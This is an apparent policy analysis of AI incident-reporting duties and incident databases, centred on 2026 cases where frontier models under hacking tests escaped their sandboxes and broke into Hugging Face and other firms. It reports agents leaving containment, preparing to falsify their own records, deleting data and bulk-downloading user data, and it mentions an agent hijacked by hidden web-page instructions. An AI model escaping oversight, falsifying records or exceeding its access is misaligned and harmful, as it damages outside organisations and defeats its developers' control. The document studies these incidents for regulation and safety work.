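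Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could follow in December or January, according to a 6 December report by Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, which cites Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It had asked whether the break-ins affected any organization based in the EU. Hugging Face is an American company with an office in Paris, so the answer may not be simple.

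According to the same sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. It then wouldn't have to prove that the intrusion caused one of the four serious harms, but it would still have to show that the research exemption doesn't apply.

The AI Office can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it gained this power only on 2 August 2026, after the intrusion. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that companies can be fined for giving incomplete or misleading information. The Office may therefore find it easier to punish a bad answer to its October questions than a late report in July.

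### High-risk systems

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring tools. The provider has at most 15 days to report a serious incident to a national authority, 10 if someone has died, and 2 if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure.

The Commission consulted on draft guidance for Article 73 from 26 September to 7 November 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance* lists some of the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction, including sudden drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour. The guidance has become less urgent because the high-risk rules now start in December 2027 or August 2028. Even if they were already in force, those rules would not cover OpenAI's hacking test or an agent that buys hinges.

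### Three US state laws

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The July intrusion doesn't meet any of them. The fourth category has three conditions, all of which must be true:

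1. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. It does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.
3. Its behaviour demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the first two conditions were arguably met and the third would be the hardest to meet. METR has since strengthened the case for the first by finding that some agents had prepared to falsify their own records. The second also looks met, because OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking skill, not to test whether agents would deceive it.

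The incident meets only part of the third condition. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, which fairly describes what happened. But the risk must be one of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and a break-in at a company that hosts datasets falls far short of that. OpenAI could reasonably have decided that it had nothing to report.

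California's SB 53 covers frontier models whether or not they are on sale, and asks developers to state whether an incident involved internal use, so the models' unreleased status wouldn't have prevented the law from applying. If the intrusion had qualified as reportable, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it, counting from the day it discovered its role. If New York's RAISE Act had been in force, its 72-hour reporting deadline would have fallen on 23 July.

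Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that a developer often can't tell before an investigation whether a model deceived it or how much the risk has increased. Reports are supposed to supply that information, so it makes little sense to require a report only once the developer has it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario". Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the term refers to a model taking a risky action its developer did not intend.

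The bill also contains a reporting duty. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* lists the triggers:

- at least ten people killed
- damage of $100 million
- a model undermining an order to shut it down
- a model concealing from monitors what it can do or has done
- a loss of control, as the bill defines it

The July intrusion would probably count as a loss of control, but the duty applies only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that it didn't have to report. The sponsors cited the intrusion as a reason for the bill, yet the draft might not cover it, probably because the draft is dated 13 July, before anyone had made the incident public.

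A court might decide that the structured testing ended when the agents left their sandbox, but it would be better not to rely on that. The exclusion in the state laws is more sensible because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour in question. It would exempt a test of whether a model will hide its abilities, but not an unplanned attack on a third party.

The later bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy concerns hacking charges against operators of AI agents. Prosecutors can bring these charges only if someone tells them about the break-in.

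### What the victim has to report

Hugging Face may have had legal duties in July, even though it had done nothing wrong. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization in charge of personal data must notify a data protection authority within 72 hours after learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people concerned if the risk to them is high. Users' credentials would normally count as personal data. If Hugging Face learned on 13 July that the agents had taken European users' credentials, it had until 16 July, the day it published its disclosure, to notify the authority.

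NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, covers medium and large organizations in 18 sectors, including cloud computing. Hugging Face runs other people's applications and rents out computing power, so it may well be covered. A covered organization must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report about a month later. Where appropriate, it must also tell customers if the incident is likely to affect their service.

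In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 would give companies 72 hours to report a substantial incident to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version, and moved the target to May 2026. Nobody has to report under the rule until a final version takes effect. Even then, Hugging Face would have to report only if it falls within one of the critical-infrastructure sectors the rule covers.

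None of these duties requires the victim to know who attacked it, so Hugging Face could have met them while the model was still unidentified. A victim does have to know that an incident happened, and the companies that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed, so any GDPR deadline for them could start only once Anthropic told them.

The next table applies all the rules to the July intrusion.

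| Rule | Does it cover an unreleased model under test? | Was the harm serious enough? | Who would report? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Disputed, but it covers GPT-5.6 Sol | Disputed | OpenAI | Probably reportable; OpenAI reported it |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No, because hacking tests aren't a high-risk use | Not relevant | Nobody | No duty |
| SB 53 | Yes | Doubtful | OpenAI | Probably no duty |
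| RAISE Act and SB 315 | Yes | Doubtful | OpenAI | Not yet in force |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, but not during structured testing | Probably | OpenAI | Only a bill; probably no duty |
| GDPR | Not relevant | Yes, if personal data was at risk | Hugging Face | Probably a duty |
| NIS2 | Not relevant | Probably | Hugging Face | A duty if it counts as a cloud company |
| US critical-infrastructure rule | Not relevant | Probably | Hugging Face | No duty without a final rule in force |

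### Mandatory or voluntary reporting

Arnold and Llerena argue that voluntary reporting penalizes companies that disclose problems, because they attract more scrutiny than companies that stay quiet. Google's conduct supports this argument. Google decided that it didn't have to disclose its model's three break-ins, and for weeks OpenAI and Anthropic took most of the criticism for a problem that Google shared.

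The best public account of the Hugging Face intrusion was OpenAI's August report, which no law required. The state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena list what they would want to know instead, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, whether there had been earlier warnings, and how long OpenAI took to tell those affected. The report covered much of this, but OpenAI published it only after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion, so it is poor evidence of what developers would volunteer about an incident nobody else had noticed.

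Fear of liability is an obstacle to reporting. California's lawsuit relies partly on OpenAI's own admissions about losing control of its agents, so other companies have reason to fear that their disclosures will be used against them. Under the Code of Practice, reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. The US critical-infrastructure law goes further and keeps the report itself out of court, though the underlying records can still be used as evidence. AI reporting laws could include the same protection.

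Companies also object to the **burden**. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* calls the draft template for high-risk systems extensive, and the deadlines fall when engineers are busiest. A company covered by several laws may have to report the same break-in to several authorities. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for EU incident reports, which would help. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice first and a full report once the incident is over, with periodic reports for less urgent matters. They also warn that if a duty to report depends on a company's own risk assessments, and those have no minimum standard, the company has a reason to assess less carefully.

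How secret reports should be is harder to settle. Companies will write franker reports if competitors and attackers can't read them, but a report that stays in one state agency does little good. Arnold and Llerena want governments to pass the information on to federal officials, allied countries and companies with the same vulnerability. They note that some state laws limit what a state may share from developers' assessments of their internal models.

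Developers can't report incidents they don't know about. Outside researchers found the activity on the German wiki and at RubyGems. Hennis points out that the Code of Practice already lists monitoring public forums and software repositories as one way developers may watch their models. Under the Code, developers should also consider near misses in their risk assessments, but they don't have to report each one.

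The case for mandatory reporting is stronger overall than the case for voluntary reporting, as long as the first report is short and confidential. The event that triggers a report should be easy to recognise, such as an agent entering someone else's system without permission. Otherwise, developers will spend the first week debating whether the harm was "serious". They can still publish the details of the incident voluntarily.

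### Who has to tell the affected party

None of the AI laws in the first table requires an operator or developer to tell an outside organization that an agent harmed it. OpenAI could have satisfied Article 55 by writing to the AI Office without contacting Hugging Face.

The closest existing duties apply between parties that already have a relationship. Under the GDPR, a company that processes personal data for another must tell that company about a breach without undue delay, and that company may then have to tell the people whose data was involved. NIS2 can require organizations to warn their customers. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether their contracts with model providers and testing firms require notice of incidents that spread from those vendors' systems to their own. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't help the hinge supplier or the tile importer, which have no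 contract with anyone behind the agent.

The supplier lost a morning's orders and the importer lost a price list. Neither loss involves personal data, critical infrastructure or a catastrophic risk, and it would be hard to call either one serious harm to property. Under the present rules, both companies would have to rely on someone else choosing to tell them what happened.

Lawmakers could close this gap without creating a new authority. They could require an operator that learns its agent entered or disrupted an outsider's systems to tell that outsider directly, whether or not the incident is serious enough to report to the state. The operator could delay the notice if police asked it to. This rule would burden operators less than most of the duties in the table, because they would only have to write to one company about facts they already have.

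## AI incident databases

A notice covers one incident and goes to one victim, so anyone who wants to compare incidents needs a collection of them. The best-known public collections are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC repository, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries.

### What counts as an incident

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm.

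The AIID defines an incident differently, as an alleged harm or "near harm" in which an AI system played an important part (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). A near harm is a near miss in which the system helped start a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, but something outside the system stopped it. Potential harm that hasn't happened yet, or that nobody has detected, is an "issue". A vulnerability, meaning a weakness in a system, is an issue until someone exploits it or comes close to doing so.

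Suppose an agent has a login to a tile importer's web shop. The OECD column applies its definitions, which don't mention near misses separately.

| What happens | Usual term | AIID | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the price list | Incident | Incident | Incident |
| A clerk notices the agent starting to delete it and cuts off its access | Near miss | Incident | Hazard |
| The agent's own harness blocks the deletion | Contained failure | Usually not an incident | Probably a hazard |
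| A researcher shows that hidden text could make the agent delete it | Vulnerability | Issue | Probably a hazard |

The AISI case from July 2026 resembles the second row, because the project's maintainer refused the agent's malicious code. The AIID lists the case as an incident, although AISI found no real-world harm. Aviation uses the word similarly. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail* explains that a cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns someone.

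### How the databases make their entries

People write the AIID's entries from submitted source documents, such as news articles, court filings or company disclosures, which the AIID calls reports. An editor adds each report to the existing entry for the event or, if there is none, creates a new incident ID with a title, a date and a description of about 500 characters. Separate fields list the alleged developer, the deployer (roughly, the operator), the harmed parties and the systems involved. The date should be that of the event or the first harm. If nobody has published that date, the editor uses a later one, such as the date of the first public report.

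The AIID doesn't decide whether allegations are true, which is why so many of its titles contain "reportedly". *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 148 new incident IDs between May and July 2026. IDs had reached at least 1846 by late November, but there may be fewer live entries because editors retire duplicate IDs.

The OECD's monitor is almost entirely automatic:

1. A news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day groups those about the same happening into "events" and passes on the ones that involve AI.
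2. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini discards events that look irrelevant, and GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The same models classify the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label.
4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and other fields from three articles by high-ranking outlets.
5. The system finds the ten most similar summaries already in the monitor, and o3-mini decides whether any of them belongs with the new event.

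The monitor adds new articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards at the beginning of December 2026. This figure isn't comparable with the AIID's highest number, which is roughly a tenth as large, because the monitor includes entries that the AIID would normally exclude. Its entries for 1 December, for example, include a former OpenAI researcher's warning about a future collapse in asset prices and a plan to put a data centre in orbit. Neither is an event in which an AI system harmed or nearly harmed anyone, which the AIID normally requires.

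AIAAIC has the broadest scope. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and now covers controversies as well as incidents. People can suggest cases through its form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*. AIAAIC promises to review every submission and keep it confidential, and says it is particularly interested in cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash. Google's decision not to announce its model's break-ins could therefore qualify even if, as Google says, nobody suffered damage.

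The OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025, with 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that governments and databases can exchange records. The OECD's monitor already uses some of these criteria, such as country, industry and affected stakeholders. The OECD is also developing a public submission process based on the framework, to add incidents that the news doesn't cover. The tile importer could use it to report a copied price list. A common format makes records easier to compare, but somebody still has to check the entries.

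### The Hugging Face intrusion in two databases

The AIID has one entry for the July 2026 intrusion, and the OECD's monitor has at least 11 that cover it, alone or together with other cases.

| | AIID | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 1, with 12 reports attached | At least 11, dated 20 July to 6 September |
| Date of the attack | 11 July | 11–13 July in one summary, 22 July in another |
| Developer | OpenAI | None in the earliest entry, OpenAI in later ones |
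| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed unreleased model | GPT-5.6 Sol, "ChatGPT" or Codex, depending on the entry |
| Affected party | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Hugging Face; some entries add Modal or its customer |
| Cause | A flaw in software that OpenAI used to handle packages | Usually an escape from testing; one entry blames a Codex feature |

The monitor's method explains many of the duplicates. News about the intrusion kept arriving for weeks, beyond the four-day window. The monitor also writes each summary when it adds the event. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), from 20 July, therefore names no developer, and a new entry the next day names OpenAI. Counting the entries would count one intrusion many times, and removing duplicates by matching developers would still leave two.

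Several of the later entries contain errors:

- The OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates the attack to 22 July, nine days after it had ended.
- The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment* (2026) describes breaches at Hugging Face and Modal, then adds that no agents left OpenAI's network. It classes the event as a hazard because there was "no indication of realized harm".
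- The OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the intrusion to a trial of a long-running mode for OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's own report attributes it to a cybersecurity evaluation.

The last of these could do the most damage, because a reader who trusted it would look for the cause in the wrong product. The OECD does label the text on each page as AI-written, and it states that it doesn't verify the source articles.

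The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* is much better but incomplete. Its list of harmed parties omits Modal's customer, even though one attached report's headline is about that customer. The editor's chronology begins in early July, but OpenAI has traced the agents' unauthorized internet access back to May. Both problems are easy to correct because the incident has only one entry, with a named editor.

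### Anthropic, Google and the dates

The monitor handled Anthropic's incidents the same way. An entry of 30 July covers the break-ins at three organizations, and the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, from 1 September, covers them again. The later summary correctly identifies Anthropic and a misconfigured test environment but doesn't name the three models or Irregular. The entry lists the AI system's task as "event/anomaly detection", which is what a security monitor does, but these models were taking a hacking test.

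The AI Incident Database gave each of the three incidents its own ID. *Incident 1627* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.7, mentions that the model accessed several hundred rows of a company's data. The entry's description, which is the part most people will read, doesn't mention that the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic disclosed this in a September assessment, which is among the entry's 16 attached reports.

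Dates are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to plot incidents over time:

| Intrusion | AIID entries | Date in the AIID | When the break-ins began |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 1604 | 11 July | 11 July |
| Anthropic, first three | 1627, 1628, 1629 | 30 July | April, for the earliest |
| Meta | 1649 | 5 August | Unknown |
| Google, three companies | 1700 | 1 May | May |

Anthropic hadn't published the individual dates of its incidents, so the editor had no good alternative to using the announcement date, as a note on the entry explains. But a chart drawn from the date field would show a burst of break-ins in late July, some of which were only announced then.

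The table also shows that the number of entries depends on what a company discloses. Anthropic's July disclosure covered break-ins at three organizations, and Google's model also broke into three. The AI Incident Database has three entries for the break-ins in Anthropic's disclosure and one for all of Google's, according to its *Irregular* page. Under their guide, the database's editors prefer separate entries when sources document each victim separately, and Anthropic published an account of each break-in while Google published very little.

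### The evidence that press reports lack

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, proposed a way to investigate why an agent caused harm. They divide the causes into three groups:

- **System factors** are choices in designing and developing the agent, such as dangerous material in its training data or weak filtering of its inputs.
- **Contextual factors** come from the agent's surroundings, such as its tools or a web page with hidden instructions.
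- **Cognitive errors** are failures in how the agent understands information or makes decisions, such as misreading a user's request.

An agent's cognitive error is the most immediate cause of the harm, but system and contextual factors produce the error. When the travel agency's booking agent was hijacked, the web page supplied the instruction, weak filtering let it through, and the agent made a bad decision. An investigator who looked only at the agent's mistake would miss two remedies, better filtering and blocking the page. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* acknowledges that system and contextual factors are sometimes hard to tell apart.

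Investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools to work out which factors were involved in an incident. Databases built from public sources rarely have these, because an agent's reasoning or browsing history may contain private data and trade secrets. This problem predates AI agents. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) found that a system's goal is nearly always public and its technology often is, but experts have to infer the technical cause of the failure.

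The Hugging Face intrusion is a favourable test, since few incidents have produced so much published evidence:

| Information needed | Public | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Hugging Face's timeline of about 17,600 actions; payloads that outside researchers reassembled; METR's findings from more than a thousand transcripts | The full set of transcripts, with the agents' reasoning |
| System documentation and access | OpenAI's description of the test environment; GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use in a public version | Access to the research prototype that did most of the damage |
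| Tools | The role of the Artifactory package store, and JFrog's published list of flaws in it | OpenAI's confirmation of which listed flaws the agents used, except for one |

The public evidence is strongest on context, showing how the agents got out and what they could reach. It is weakest on cognitive errors, because only a few outsiders have read the agents' reasoning and METR couldn't question the prototype. The framework's three categories also don't clearly cover what OpenAI's staff knew and decided. This is a gap, since the decision to restart the evaluations on 7 July did as much to cause the intrusion as anything in the model.

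Even this much evidence took time to appear. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) described the evidence available on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's technical report. By then the OECD's monitor had published at least six entries.

### What the counts can show

The AIID added 108 incident IDs between November 2025 and January 2026 and 148 between May and July, a rise of 37%. At least 15 of the 148 concern manipulated media in Kosovo. Atherton explains that reports about the country's election led him to search its local press and work backwards. Without those 15, the rise would be 23%. The search was worth doing because it preserved cases that the international press had ignored, but the cases it added can't be used to judge whether AI became more harmful that summer.

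Even perfectly consistent editing wouldn't solve the problem, because a count of incidents isn't a rate. In the invented figures below, the number of entries doubles from 20 to 40 for four different reasons:

| | Agents in use | Harmful events per 10,000 agents | Harmful events | Share that the press reports | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 1 million | 1 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| More use | 2 million | 1 | 200 | 20% | 40 |
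| More attention | 1 million | 1 | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| More harmful agents | 1 million | 2 | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Safer agents, far more use | 4 million | 0.5 | 200 | 20% | 40 |

In the last row, each agent is half as dangerous, yet the number of incidents in the database still doubles. Knowing how many agents are in use would distinguish some of these cases, but it would not show whether recorded incidents increased because agents became more harmful or because harmful events received more attention. Distinguishing those two causes requires finding out how many harmful events never reach the press.

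The OECD notes on the front page of its incident monitor that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Like the rising count, this share is not a reliable measure of harm, because it also falls when newspapers write more about AI companies' profits.

A developer's search of its own records comes closer to a real rate because the total number of runs is known. Anthropic's July review found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. The review covered only one company's tests and missed a fourth incident.

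The databases are more useful for questions that don't depend on totals, such as whether a kind of failure has happened, how organizations responded, and which cases have something in common. For example, the AIID's page for Irregular lists Anthropic's and Meta's incidents together, so a reader can see that they involved the same contractor. But such a page can only connect incidents that someone has made public.

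### A confidential reporting body

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep the relevant records and give them to investigators on request. A confidential reporting body could serve as the investigator. It could take reports from developers, testers and victims, examine the logs, and send out anonymized warnings, much as NASA does with reports from pilots. MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative, launched in October 2024, is a partial precedent. It let companies report attacks and accidents involving AI systems and receive anonymized information about other companies' cases.

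The best argument for such a body is that two months passed between OpenAI's first internal warnings and its announcement. The announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic found three break-ins within about a day. A confidential warning in late May could have prompted the same search, and Irregular could have closed its open connection in time to prevent some of the later break-ins.

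The body could compare reports from both sides of an incident, as a coordinator can in vulnerability disclosure. It could also ask companies how many agents they run, a number they may be unwilling to publish.

The hardest problem is getting developers and victims to trust the body that collects incident reports. OpenAI faces lawsuits over its agents, and its lawyers would want to know whether a plaintiff could obtain its reports. Keeping the reports out of court, as the US critical-infrastructure law does, would ease that worry. Victims might suspect the body of shielding the companies it depends on for information, and putting their representatives on its board would ease that suspicion. Neither measure would help much if developers could stop reporting after an unwelcome finding, so the largest ones should have to take part.

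The AI industry could afford to fund the body, even if it needed several times as many reviewers as estimated here. METR's review at OpenAI took three people six days, or 18 person-days. At that rate, 50 investigations a year would need 900 person-days, or about four full-time reviewers. This estimate is low because METR covered only part of one incident, and it leaves out the lawyers, secure storage and staff to screen out trivial reports that the body would also need. A compulsory levy would be better than donations, which a displeased developer could withdraw.

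The objection about secrecy is partly right. A company could file a confidential report and then tell everyone else that it had done its duty. The body's archive of stolen passwords and working attack methods would also attract attackers, so the body should delete passwords once it has made hashes for comparison, and keep full transcripts only as long as they are needed for an investigation.

Confidentiality is easiest to justify for near misses, where no outsider needs to repair anything. When an agent has harmed someone, the body should contact the victim directly to confirm that the developer has explained what happened. It should also publish a summary by a fixed date, along with the number of reports it received and the number of agent runs they came from. The public databases could then link to the summary, and researchers could start calculating incident rates.
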